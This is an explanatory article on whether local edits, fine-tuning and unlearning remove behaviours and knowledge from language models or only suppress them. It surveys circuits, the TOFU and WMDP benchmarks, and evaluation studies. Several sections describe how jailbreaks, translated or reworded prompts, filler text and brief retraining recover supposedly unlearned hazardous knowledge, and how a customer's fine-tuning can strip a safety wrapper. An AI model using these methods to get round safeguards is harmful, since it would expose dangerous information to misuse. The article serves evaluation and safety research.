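# Do local edits to a neural network change its behaviour, or only its answers on tested inputs? A comparison with fine-tuning

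## What is a local edit, and when does it change a model substantively?

A large language model is a neural network that computes how likely each possible next word is, given the preceding text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and most current models have billions of them. After training, the developer may find faults in the model, such as an outdated fact, a tendency to produce insults, or detailed knowledge of dangerous viruses. Retraining from scratch to fix each fault would cost too much, so researchers change the existing model.

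Researchers change a trained model in two broad ways. Fine-tuning is further training on new examples, usually with all the weights free to change. A local edit deliberately changes a small, chosen part of the network and leaves the rest as it was. After either one, researchers check the model's answers on some inputs, but those answers may not show how it handles inputs they didn't try. Local edits are intuitively appealing because removing a mechanism sounds more thorough than training the model to give new answers, but whether it is depends on how many mechanisms produce the original answer. Judging that requires some knowledge of the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all of today's language models.

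### The parts of a transformer

A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and starts with one vector, a list of numbers, for each. Every layer then adds to each vector, and the running total at a token position is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel because it does no processing itself and all layers pass information through it. Whatever one layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it.

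Attention heads and feed-forward layers (MLPs) are the two kinds of component that add to the stream. An attention head moves information between positions. It computes weights for the current and earlier tokens, takes the weighted sum of their vectors, multiplies that sum by a matrix and adds the result to the stream at the current token. Heads in the same layer work independently, and their outputs are summed. An MLP handles one position at a time and consists of thousands of neurons. Each neuron has an activation n, which depends on how well the stream matches the neuron's input pattern, and a fixed output vector w. The neuron adds n × w to the stream.

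After the last layer, a final matrix turns the stream into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A higher logit means a more probable token. Because the stream is a sum and the final matrix is linear, each logit is also a sum, with one term for each attention head, one for each MLP neuron, and one for the original token vector (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*). The margin, which is the difference between the logits of two candidate answers, splits up in the same way.

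The split can go further, because a head in layer 2 works partly on what a head in layer 1 added. Information therefore also travels through chains of components, called computation paths. In a model with two layers, one head in each and no MLPs, multiplying out the layers with the heads' attention weightings held fixed gives four terms, one for each path from the token to the output: direct, through head 1 only, through head 2 only, and through head 1 and then head 2. A large model has an enormous number of such paths. A set of paths that does one job is called a circuit.

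Transformers rescale the residual stream before each block and before the final matrix, and the terms add up exactly only while that scale stays fixed. Removing one term changes the scale for all the others. Later components also depend, often non-linearly, on the outputs of earlier ones.

### Four kinds of local edit

Ablation means switching off a component, path or direction by replacing its value with zero or an average. Li, Davies and Nadeau (2023), in *Circuit Breaking*, rewrote GPT-2 Small, an early language model, as a graph with 158 nodes (the input, the output, every head and every MLP layer) and 11,611 connections. To ablate one connection, they replace the sender's term in the receiver's input and leave the sender's contributions to all other components unchanged. To ablate a direction, given by a unit vector u, researchers replace the residual stream h with h − (h·u)u, which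 removes its component along u. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) lists six choices that researchers make in any ablation, including the replacement value, the token positions and how finely to divide the network.

An ablation can also remove more than its target. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) examines a small artificial network in which two features lie in opposite directions along one axis, so deleting the axis to remove one feature also removes the other.

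A second kind of edit rewrites a weight matrix by formula. Suppose that the vector k enters a matrix W when the model processes "Eiffel Tower", and that an output v would lead the later layers to answer "Rome" where they used to answer "Paris". The smallest change that turns k into v is

W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk).

This step is one line of linear algebra and requires no training run. For any other input vector q, the output shifts by (v − Wk) times (k·q)/(k·k). A paraphrase whose vector at that layer resembles k therefore gets most of the edit, and one whose vector is perpendicular to k gets none. Published methods use more complex formulas that protect unrelated inputs. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) write in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* that one aim of such editing is for the new answer to also appear when the prompt is "The landmark known as the Eiffel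 Tower can be found in".

The third kind of edit targets chosen MLP neurons. The researcher either sets their activations to a fixed value, such as zero, or changes the weights that determine when they fire and what they add to the layer's output.

The fourth is localized training, which is fine-tuning in which only components chosen beforehand may change. SalUn, one of the methods that *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) reviews, scores weights by their relevance to the data to be removed and modifies only the relevant ones. Localized training is a hybrid, because the location of the change is chosen deliberately but its content comes from examples, as in ordinary fine-tuning.

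Li and colleagues offered an argument for preferring an edit with few moving parts. Their fine-tuning baseline minimises

loss on ordinary text − α × loss on the bad examples,

where α sets how hard to push. Ordinary text contains further instances of the bad behaviour that nobody collected, and the first term rewards the model for continuing to predict them well. The best solution, by the letter of the objective, is thus to memorise the collected examples, fail on those and carry on as before everywhere else. A network with over a hundred million weights has ample room to do that. A choice of which connections to cut, out of 11,611, has far less.

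That seems right for memorisation. It leaves open whether the connections the search selects produce the whole behaviour or only the part that the collected examples trigger.

### A toy example with two paths

Suppose a model answers "Paris" when its margin for "Paris" over "Rome" is positive. The margin is the sum of the contributions from two paths, minus a constant 2 that favours "Rome". Both paths are active on every wording of the question, but in different proportions. Paths 1 and 2 contribute 4 and 1 on the wording that the researcher tests, and 1 and 4 on a paraphrase. Before any edit, the margin is therefore +3 on both wordings.

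| Change to the model | Tested wording | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 + 1 − 2 = +3 | 1 + 4 − 2 = +3 |
| Cut path 1 | 0 + 1 − 2 = −1 | 0 + 4 − 2 = +2 |
| Fine-tune: add a detector of the tested wording, worth −6 | 4 + 1 − 2 − 6 = −3 | 1 + 4 − 2 = +3 |
| Remove both paths | 0 + 0 − 2 = −2 | 0 + 0 − 2 = −2 |

A researcher who traces the answer on the tested wording will find path 1, which contributes most to the answer there. Cutting it changes that answer, so the edit passes the test, but the model still answers "Paris" to the paraphrase. Fine-tuning has the same result in this case, because it has added a component that activates on the tested wording and outweighs both paths but leaves them intact. The answer changes on both wordings only if both paths are removed.

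Either method could avoid the shallow result by using many wordings. Fine-tuning might then shrink both paths, and a search might find both paths to cut. The result also depends on what replaces the ablated path. If path 1 is set to its average over the two wordings, 2.5, instead of zero, the margins become +1.5 and +4.5. The edit then fails even on the wording used to test it, and the model favours "Paris" more strongly on the paraphrase than before.

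Real models show the same kind of divided labour. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied how four instruction-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters judge statements true or false. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct they found a single MLP neuron that accounts for 52.7% of the margin, added up over a true statement and its false twin. In each of the other three models, a pair of neurons accounts for 54 to 57%. That is remarkable concentration for a network of this size, and still not enough to settle the answer. When they gave the Llama neuron the activation it has on the opposite statement, which is harsher than switching it off, the combined margin fell from 7.78 to 3.67. It stayed positive, so the remaining components still favoured the right verdict on average. (They used only pairs that the intact model judged correctly.)

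The other paths may also shift when one of them goes. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, ablated an attention layer in a 7-billion-parameter model while it completed factual sentences, and saw a later attention layer contribute more to the answer than it had before. They took this for self-repair. Ahmad and colleagues propose a less exotic mechanism. They write a later component's contribution to the verdict as

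E(λ) = own + γλ,

where λ is the strength of the signal from the main neurons: 1 in the intact model, 0 with the signal gone, −1 with it reversed. Where γ is negative, the component opposes the main neurons all along, and ablating them merely lifts the opposition. Of 81 later components that they tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and in 52 of those it was negative. They had picked the 81 because their outputs promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, so the proportion need not hold for the rest of the network. Either way, the drop in the margin after a cut can understate what the path was contributing.

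The detector in the toy example also has a counterpart in real models. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) applied five common unlearning methods, which are meant to make a model lose certain knowledge, to a small Llama 3.2 model. Accuracy on the forget set, the facts to be lost, fell to 0%. In most of the resulting models, inhibiting influence changed much more than supporting influence. This is roughly the pattern that adding a −6 and leaving the 4 and the 1 unchanged would produce.

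### Three senses of "substantive"

People who call an edit substantive, or deep, may mean any of three things:

1. The output changes on inputs that nobody used to make or test the edit.
2. The computation that produced the old output has changed.
3. The information is no longer in the weights.

Each of these can hold without the next. If the toy model has a detector that fires on every wording of the question and again contributes −6, the margins are −3 and −3. The answer then changes for every wording, while paths 1 and 2 compute exactly what they did before. *Hidden not Deleted* builds this case in its artificial network by freezing the part that encodes the features and training only the part that reports them, so the network stops reporting a feature but still encodes it.

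An edit can change a model's computation while leaving all the information in place. Li and colleagues apply their cuts while the model runs, so the original weights remain on disk and anyone can restore the original model by removing the list of cuts.

A deeper change also does not guarantee a shallower one. Cutting path 1 changes the computation on the paraphrase, lowering the margin from +3 to +2, but the answer is still "Paris". Even a model that never contained a fact may infer it from related facts. Anyone who claims that an edit "worked" therefore needs to specify in which sense.

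For misuse, the third sense matters most. Roger (2024), in *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, points out that if a model only fails to answer known prompts, anyone who finds a new prompt can still get the information. He and Aghyad Deeb found that the techniques they tried were closer to training a model to refuse than to removing information. From here on, suppression means that the behaviour stops on some inputs while the computation or information behind it remains. Removal means that the computation or information is gone, so that no input brings it back and restoring it is about as hard as learning it from scratch.

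### The ideal comparison

"Afresh" implies a comparison with a model that never trained on the material. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, call this model the oracle and define it as a model trained on the same data with everything directly related to the unwanted capability filtered out.

The result of retraining depends on which data is left out. Let D be the training data, S the examples in the forget set, and S_full every example of the behaviour in D. Triantafillou and colleagues distinguish retraining on D without S from retraining on D without S_full. Only the second produces a model that was never trained on the behaviour. Under the first, the retrained model may still get the examples in S right, because it generalises from similar ones that remain in the training data. That is acceptable when a person asks for their own records to be deleted,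 but useless when the aim is to remove a dangerous skill and S holds a few hundred examples of it.

An edit can also go too far by this yardstick. A toy model that never saw the Eiffel Tower would have neither path and a margin of −2 on both wordings. With the detector, the margin is −3, so the edited model rejects "Paris" more strongly than a model that never saw the tower. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) measured this effect on TOFU, a benchmark of facts about invented authors for which a retrained reference model exists. Methods that push down the probability of the forbidden answers diverged from the reference's output probabilities by 0.7 to 1.2, compared with about 0.1 for methods that try to restore the earlier distribution.

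Even a perfect match in outputs doesn't settle whether a model has changed in the third sense. Lee and colleagues trained a model of 100 million parameters on English and Korean text, and a second model of the same design, the oracle, on only the English text. They then trained the bilingual model to reproduce the oracle's output probabilities on both languages until the two models' outputs barely differed. Judged by its outputs on such text, the bilingual model had lost its Korean. But when both models were then trained on Korean for 500 steps, the bilingual model learned it much faster than the oracle. A third network, which started from random weights and was trained on the same oracle outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle, so the bilingual model's advantage must have come from what its original weights retained. These are very small models, but the experiment isolates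 the point unusually well because it had a real oracle for comparison.

Most researchers have no reference model trained without the relevant examples. Nobody can list every text that taught a large model a given behaviour, and Triantafillou and colleagues concede that for very general abilities, such as edge detection in images, there may be no natural set of examples to leave out. Retraining a large model just to obtain a reference would also use the compute that the edit was meant to save. In practice, researchers usually make the comparison indirectly, for example by retraining the edited model briefly and measuring how quickly the behaviour returns.

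## How can one tell whether a behaviour was removed or only suppressed?

Brief retraining is one of several tests that researchers use to tell removal from suppression. *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (Lynch, Guo and colleagues, 2024) brings together many of these tests and applies them to "Who's Harry Potter", a model that Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich had made the year before. They had fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on text in which generic words replaced the names and terms of the Harry Potter books. They then had GPT-4 grade how much familiarity with the books the model's completions showed, and the grade was 77% lower than the original model's.

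Lynch and colleagues suspected that the grade exaggerated how much the model had forgotten, because a completion earns a high grade by using Harry Potter terms, which the fine-tuning had taught the model to avoid. By that grade, the model had lost three quarters of its knowledge of the books. But when they asked short-answer trivia questions instead, the fine-tuned model did slightly better than the original.

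Their other tests were translated questions, jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's training), hints in the prompt, brief fine-tuning, probes, questions on neighbouring topics, and a comparison with telling the original model to feign ignorance. None of the 17 earlier works they surveyed included tests with jailbreaks or other languages, and only one included retraining the model.

### The two standard benchmarks

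Most later studies apply such tests to one of two benchmarks. The first, *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024), contains generated profiles of 200 invented authors, with 20 question-answer pairs about each. An experimenter fine-tunes a model on all 200 and then tries to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of them (1, 5 or 10%). The remaining authors form the retain set, the data on which performance should stay the same. Because the authors are fictitious, the experimenter can easily make a model that never learned the forgotten ones by fine-tuning another copy of the starting model on the retain set only.

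TOFU's main score, forget quality, compares the two models. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) describes it as the p-value of a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks whether two sets of numbers could come from the same distribution. A value near 1 means that the test found no difference between the models' outputs. The test could still have missed one, particularly in the 1% version, where it uses only 40 questions.

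*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduces the second benchmark, WMDP, short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. Its multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity stand in for dangerous knowledge. A model that guesses among the four options scores 25%. Models learn this material during their original training, which makes WMDP closer than TOFU to the misuse that worries people, but also means that researchers seldom have a matching model trained without it.

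### Rewording, translation and answer format

The easiest test is to ask the model the same question in different words. If the answer comes back and the model could not have guessed it, the information was still there. Failing to recover the answer is much weaker evidence that it was removed, because nobody can try every prompt. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) therefore scores each method by the most effective jailbreak tested against it. This is sensible for assessing misuse, since an attacker needs only one jailbreak that works.

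Early results looked bad for unlearning. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024) reported that simple prompting strategies raised accuracy on unlearning benchmarks by up to 1,750%. In June 2025, Jang, Hossain and colleagues tested eight methods on WMDP's biology questions in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*. They rewrote the questions as conversations and poems, removed technical terms, translated the questions, and put irrelevant text in front of them.

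Jang and colleagues looked most closely at two methods, RMU, which disturbs a model's internal activations on hazardous topics, and ELM (Erasure of Language Memory). They applied both to Zephyr-7B, which answers 66.5% of the questions correctly before unlearning. Both methods lowered accuracy to about 30%, but in different ways. The ELM model replied with one of the four letters 90% of the time and was usually wrong. The RMU model gave a valid letter only 40% of the time and was right in about 40% of those cases. The researchers scored each of its other replies as 25% correct, the expected result of a random guess, so part of RMU's low score came from badly formatted replies.

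Adding filler text in Hindi raised the ELM model's accuracy to 57.3%. No rewording had a comparable effect on the other methods. RMU and two others resisted rewording while preserving the model's general ability. The remaining four also resisted it, but their models did worse on a short general-knowledge exam, so some of their robustness may just be damage to the model. The retraining results discussed below contradict Jang and colleagues' description of RMU's effect as robust knowledge removal.

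*Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026), a study from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft, is less reassuring. Microsoft Research presented it in November 2026 in the post *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026). Gupta and colleagues compared six methods on TOFU, using Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Two work through the prompt and leave the weights unchanged. Their forget quality fell almost to zero as the forget set grew, so the researchers attacked only the other four, which fine-tune the model. A second language model wrote and revised the attacks in eight styles, such as role play and false claims of authority. A third graded each reply from 0 to 1 for how much of the right answer it revealed, and any score above 0.2 counted as a successful attack.

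| Unlearning method | Forget quality | Attack success, all styles | Direct question | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% | 77.5% | 47.5% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% | 80.0% | 50.0% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% | 80.0% | 45.0% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% | 82.5% | 70.0% |
| None | – | 87.5% | – | – |

The range of 72.8 to 84.3% covers four methods and rests on 40 questions about two authors. Some of the recovery is beyond doubt, because under attack the NPO model reproduced word for word a 27-word sentence that no model could guess, about how one author's parents had influenced his style.

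The range is still a poor estimate of the share of facts that survived. Direct questions, the simplest style, did about as well as the average attack, so either these models needed little prompting to answer or the grader was lenient. A human check of ten replies agreed with the grader on seven. In one of the other three, the model had made up occupations for an author's parents, and the grader gave the reply 0.739. Some facts are also easy to guess, such as the paper's lead example, that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City. A model that had never been trained on either author would get some of these right. The paper gives no attack rate for such a model, so the top of the scale is known to be 87.5% but the bottom is unknown.

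In seven other languages the leak rate was far lower, at 2.95% (33 of 1,116 replies). But Gupta and colleagues measured this rate by word overlap with the reference answer, and they caution against equating the two figures. They say they translated the questions but don't mention translating the reference answers. If the references stayed in English, a correct reply in Arabic or Japanese script would share almost no words with them. The results are consistent with this problem, since German had the highest rate, 10% for each of the four methods, and Arabic, Hindi and Japanese had no measured leaks.

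*Multilingual Amnesia* (2026), also using TOFU, instead measured the probability of the forgotten answers and found that forgetting transfers better between some languages than others. When a model unlearned the answers in English or French, their probability in the other language fell to 0.12 or 0.13, close to the 0.09 or 0.10 of a model that never learned about the authors. Between English and Persian, the probability stayed at 0.56 to 0.59.

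### The probability of whole answers

A model may fail a multiple-choice question only because it no longer produces the letters properly. To get round this, a researcher can ignore the reply and check which of the four letters has the highest logit. Jang and colleagues found that the results of this check closely matched the replies, which suggests that formatting problems weren't masking knowledge in most of the models. The check still depends on the letters, however, and unlearning may have disrupted the link between each letter and its answer.

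Comparing the probabilities of full answers avoids relying on the multiple-choice letters. Suppose an edited model gives each letter 25% but assigns a probability of 0.20 to "The World Health Organization was founded in 1948" and 0.02 to the same sentence with 1949. The true sentence is still ten times as probable as the false one. TOFU's truth ratio uses the same principle. It divides the probability of altered, wrong answers by that of a paraphrased right answer, so a low ratio means that the model gives the right answer a higher probability.

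The ratio is below 1 even for a model that never learned the fact, because some wrong answers are less plausible than the true one even without that knowledge. In *Multilingual Amnesia*, the English ratio was 0.48 for a model that had learned about the authors and 0.67 for one that hadn't. Interpreting the score therefore requires a reference model.

It also covers only the prompt on which the researcher computes it. In the 1% version of TOFU, the four models that Gupta and colleagues attacked had ratios of 0.68 to 0.73, about what one would expect from a model without the knowledge, yet one of them later produced the 27-word sentence. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) recommends collecting free-form answers as well, partly because multiple-choice scores cannot fully capture a model's learned tendency to decline to answer.

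### Probes

A probe is a small classifier trained to read information, such as which of two answers is right, from a model's internal activations. It can find information that never reaches the output. Lynch and colleagues trained linear probes on the residual stream of the Harry Potter model. On easy two-choice questions, these probes identified the right answer as accurately as probes trained on the original model.

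The standard objection is that a probe may learn the answers itself instead of reading them from the model. The residual stream of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model holds 4,096 numbers per token, and a linear classifier with that many inputs can fit almost any labelling of a few thousand examples. High accuracy on the training questions is therefore no evidence that the model kept the knowledge. Accuracy on new questions is better evidence, but the probe may have picked up cues in the wording, such as a tendency for right answers to sound more specific. Training the same probe on a model that never saw the material would expose this. Lynch and colleagues also got similar results with a probe trained without labels showing which answers are right.

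A probe that finds nothing is harder to interpret. Jang and colleagues' probes could read little from the ELM model on ordinary questions, but could read the answers well once the Hindi filler text was added. The weights had held the information all along; the plain question didn't bring it into the residual stream. For RMU, the probes found nothing useful with any prompt. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, point out that people have nonetheless jailbroken RMU models, and conclude that linear probes are too weak to detect everything the weights contain.

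### Relearning tests

Lynch and colleagues tested relearning by briefly fine-tuning the Harry Potter model on excerpts from the first three books. After 8,000 sentences, its familiarity with Harry Potter was close to the original model's. However, the model may have learned the material anew from those sentences, so the result doesn't show that the knowledge had only been suppressed.

Deeb and Roger test whether unlearning removes facts from a model's weights or only suppresses them. They start with facts that nobody can infer from one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and apply unlearning to all of them. They then randomly divide the facts into a set T, for retraining, and a set V, for testing. If retraining on T also brings back the correct answers for V, those answers must still have been in the weights, since T contains no information about them. This can happen because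 unlearning may have trained the model to suppress such answers in general, and retraining on T reverses that suppression for V as well.

They also define removal exactly. Let Y be the answer to a question that nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Let θ be the weights after training and U the unlearning procedure. U has removed the answer if and only if

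I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. Had the true year been 1949, in other words, the weights after unlearning should not be predictably different. High accuracy on V after retraining rules this out.

For the main experiments they used Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and three sets of facts from its original training: years of 20th-century events, general exam questions, and WMDP. Several WMDP questions draw on the same piece of information, so they filtered those out. T contained 628 questions and V contained 157. They unlearned the facts as plain sentences but retrained and tested with multiple-choice questions, so that a change of format would not count as forgetting. The three unlearning methods were RMU, training on random wrong answers, and gradient difference, which trains the model to do badly on the forget set and well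 on the retain set. They tuned each method so that accuracy on the retain set fell by no more than 5%.

The result is a ratio:

recovery rate = accuracy on V after unlearning and retraining ÷ accuracy on V of the original model after the same retraining.

The recovery rate was at least 88% for every method on all three sets. This slightly overstates the attack's success, because blind guessing contributes to both scores in the ratio. If the original model scores 70%, a rate of 88% means a score of 61.6% after retraining. Subtracting the 25 points for guessing from both scores gives a recovery rate of about 81%. Stronger unlearning didn't help much. Even when RMU was strong enough to reduce accuracy on the retain set to 25%, retraining still restored most of the forgotten years.

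The results were different for facts that the model had learned through fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger taught it random birth years for random names and then unlearned them. RMU's recovery rate was again high, but the rates for the other two methods were below 35%. A model that had never seen the birth years reached at most 31.2% after the same retraining. If the original model scored near 100%, a recovery rate in the low thirties is about what a model that never learned the facts would get. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning stores facts more superficially. They tried only one such set of facts, but TOFU also teaches its facts by fine-tuning, and a method that passes there may fail on knowledge from the original training.

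They also checked that the test can detect knowledge they knew was present. They trained only the first half of a model's layers on the birthdays, then ran the unlearning only on the second half. Accuracy on the forgotten birthdays fell to 35%, although the layers trained on them had not changed. Retraining on T brought it back to 83%.

Work from 2026 supports the conclusion about RMU. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), an RMU version of Llama-3.1-8B regained 27 percentage points on WMDP after modest retraining. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) found that, for related methods, retraining on biology texts restored answers about cybersecurity, and vice versa. This result is more telling because biology texts cannot plausibly teach a model cybersecurity. Deeb and Roger made the same argument on a smaller scale.

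When nothing comes back, several explanations compete with removal:

- The model may be broken. In the TRIAGE study, the models that regained least included some whose general behaviour had already collapsed.
- The retraining may be too feeble. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) found that one common optimiser, plain SGD, recovered nothing from any model on TOFU, while another ruined them all.
- The retraining data may have the wrong form. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), text about the forgotten people in a different format did not restore the answers, whereas questions in the original format about other people did.
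- The model may hide each fact in a different place, in which case, as Deeb and Roger concede, retraining on T need not uncover V.

Their test also doesn't work for skills. Nobody can divide the ability to write code into independent halves.

*Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) describes a method that held up under retraining. When a model was retrained on part of the forget set, it recovered little of the rest. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) applies Deeb and Roger's test and recommends judging methods by their final accuracy on the held-out facts, since the gain in accuracy depends on how accurate each model was before retraining.

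### Comparison with a model that never trained on the material

Comparing a model's outputs with those of a model that never learned the material can show whether unlearning removed too little or went too far. In *Multilingual Amnesia*, unlearning in English reduced the probability of the forgotten English answers to 0.00, while the model that had never learned them gave 0.09. But matching outputs are weak evidence of removal. Lee and colleagues trained a bilingual model to imitate an English-only one, and it matched closely but still relearned Korean much faster.

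The strongest evidence comes from retraining both models in the same way. Whatever the never-trained model learns is what the retraining teaches, and only recovery beyond that counts as a sign of suppression. *Distance Is Not Enough* runs this control on TOFU. So did an audit of robot policies in August 2026, by Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile*. These policies are networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements, here in simulation. To remove a skill, Wang and colleagues subtracted from the weights the change that fine-tuning on that skill produces:

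edited weights = policy weights − α × (skill expert's weights − starting weights),

where α sets the strength. The subtraction alters the whole network, so it is not a local edit. When they confined it to one band of layers in the language part, the policy kept 91% of the target skill on average, though a partial subtraction is also a smaller one.

After a full subtraction, the policy failed at the target task in all 20 trials. After 250 steps of retraining, it succeeded in 17 of 20. A base model that had never learned the task still failed every trial after the same 250 steps. The gap is wide, but it comes from one skill and one training run. The base model may also not be the ideal control, since a policy that has the other nine skills could learn the tenth faster than one that starts with none. Wang and colleagues trained a policy on the other nine, but apparently used it only for a different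 comparison.

### Inputs outside the target

None of these tests detects an edit that achieves its aim by damaging the model. For example, in the robot audit, Wang and colleagues subtracted each of ten skills in turn. Subtraction failed to remove three skills, and in two cases every other skill collapsed along with the target. In the other five cases, the target skill disappeared and the policy kept a fair share of the rest. They then retested these five edits, each at its best strength, from new starting positions. All five passed the target test, with no success in 20 trials. Retention of the nine other skills, relative to the unedited policy, was 78%, 65%, 65%, 48% and 4%. Four of the five edits reduced at least one unrelated skill to zero.

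They also compared ways of removing one skill. Success on that skill fell to 0 out of 20 with subtraction, three fine-tuning methods and complete retraining without the skill, so the methods were indistinguishable on that test. Average success on the other nine skills ranged from 0% for the crudest fine-tuning method to 95.6% for retraining. Gradient difference, which trains on examples of the skills to keep, reached 88.3%, compared with 73.9% for subtraction.

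Language models show milder versions of this. The Harry Potter model lost familiarity with English mythology and with the making of the films. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes how unlearning can turn words from the forget set into triggers that worsen answers to harmless questions containing them.

### Whether suppression is enough

Some developers may not need removal. If people can reach a model only by sending it prompts, they cannot carry out the attack that a relearning test measures, and a model that reliably withholds an answer protects as well as one that lacks it. Deeb and Roger accept that making information hard enough to reach may be sufficient for safety. For a fault that matters in ordinary use, such as an outdated fact, even the simple rewording tests may be enough.

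Critics of relying on suppression reply that it is reliable only if it holds for every prompt anyone might write, and that developers tend to overestimate how well they have covered those prompts. RMU resisted many automated jailbreaks before people broke it by hand. A relearning test doesn't depend on anticipating prompts, so a developer may want to run it even on a model whose weights will stay private. The argument for suppression also fails if the developer later publishes the weights, has them stolen, or lets customers fine-tune the model.

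## What does fine-tuning change inside a model?

Fine-tuning can usually change every weight, so unlike a local edit, it can in principle rebuild any computation in a network. But researchers who have looked inside fine-tuned models have mostly found small adjustments that redirect or mask what the model learned in its original training. Exceptions include some narrow fine-tuning, which changes a model's behaviour on subjects its examples didn't cover, and one recent method that seems to change the network more deeply than standard methods do.

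### Wrappers over intact abilities

*Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) lists three things that fine-tuning might do to an unwanted ability. It might delete the ability, add a small transformation on top of it (one that negates its output, for example), or strengthen another ability that the model then uses instead. These possibilities are hard to tell apart in a large language model, because nobody knows exactly which abilities it had to begin with. The researchers therefore used small transformers whose abilities they had chosen. They compiled some with Tracr, which turns a short program directly into transformer weights. They trained others on strings from a probabilistic context-free grammar, a set of rules that generates strings at random, and put tokens at the start of each string to specify the task.

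Their main task was counting. Suppose the original model counts the a's in a string, and it is then fine-tuned on examples where the correct answer is the number of b's. In some of the fine-tuning data, the researchers fixed the difference between the two counts, so that there were always, say, three more b's than a's. The model can get these examples right by counting the a's and adding 3, without learning to count b's. This method gives the correct answer, 7, for a string with four a's and seven b's, but it also gives 7 for a string with four a's and five b's, where the correct answer is 5.

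Jain and colleagues call the step that fine-tuning adds a wrapper. If f is the original computation and g is the wrapper, the fine-tuned model still computes f and then applies g, giving g(f(x)). They count an ability as present if a linear readout at some layer yields f's output, even if the model's final answer is different. By this standard, fine-tuning rarely altered the original abilities. The wrappers were often so small that pruning a few weights or neurons made the model perform its old task again. Further fine-tuning on some of the original training data had the same effect within a few gradient steps. They found supporting results in language models trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories.

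The study's design made this outcome fairly likely. It covers only fine-tuning with a low learning rate, often ten to a thousand times lower than in the original training, and small weight updates tend to leave large structures alone. In its examples, an old skill could also help with the new one being trained. Training meant only to destroy an ability might change the model more deeply. Still, the finding has a practical consequence that doesn't depend on the number of tasks. If a model's safety training is a wrapper, a customer who fine-tunes the model for an unrelated job may remove it without meaning to.

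### The dispute over toxic neurons

Developers often fine-tune a model to stop it writing insults and obscenities, and a common method is direct preference optimisation (DPO). It uses pairs of continuations of the same prompt, one good and one bad, and minimises

L_DPO = −log σ( β × [ log(π(good) / π₀(good)) − log(π(bad) / π₀(bad)) ] ).

Here π is the probability that the model being trained gives a continuation, and π₀ is the probability that a frozen copy of the original model gives it. The constant β controls how sharply the loss responds to changes in these probabilities, and the function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the good continuation becomes more probable relative to the bad one.

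In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) studied how DPO reduces toxic output in GPT-2 Medium. They trained a probe to recognise toxic text, then picked out the MLP neurons whose output vectors point in nearly the same direction as the probe. These neurons make toxic words more likely when they fire. After DPO, their output vectors had hardly changed, but they fired less because small weight changes in earlier layers had shifted the residual stream away from the patterns that activate them. A small edit that made a few of these neurons easier to activate brought the toxic text back.

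This explanation may be too simple. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang et al., 2024) tested it by giving the toxic neurons in each original model the activations they have after DPO. If weaker firing of these neurons were the whole explanation, this change alone would reduce toxicity as much as DPO does. It achieved between 2.5% and 24% of DPO's reduction, depending on the model. The paper found that the rest of the effect was spread over many other neurons.

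The percentages depend partly on what counts as a toxic neuron. In the main version of the test, Yang and colleagues counted a neuron as toxic if its output vector was among the 256 that best match the probe. Counting more neurons as toxic might raise the share of the drop they explain above 24%, but probably not to anything near 100%.

Neither study found that DPO had removed the toxic neurons. They disagree about how DPO gets round them, and this matters for local edits. If DPO worked only by quietening a few neurons, a researcher could skip the training and quieten those neurons directly. On Yang and colleagues' numbers, copying DPO's changes to the toxic neurons would achieve a quarter of the effect at best. (Switching them off completely might achieve more, since DPO only weakens their firing.)

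*Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR)* (2025), which proposes an unlearning method, cites the toxicity work by Lee, Bai and colleagues for the broader claim that methods relying solely on backpropagation, the standard way of computing weight updates, only deactivate unwanted capabilities. A study of one behaviour in a small model is limited support for such a general claim. Whether the claim also holds for knowledge depends on what the unlearning methods train a model to do.

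### What the unlearning losses specify

Ordinary fine-tuning minimises −log π(y), where π(y) is the probability of the desired answer y given the prompt. Gradient ascent, the simplest unlearning method, reverses the sign. It minimises

L_GA = log π(y)

averaged over the forget set, so each update makes the unwanted answers less likely. (The name comes from the fact that lowering L_GA means climbing the ordinary loss.)

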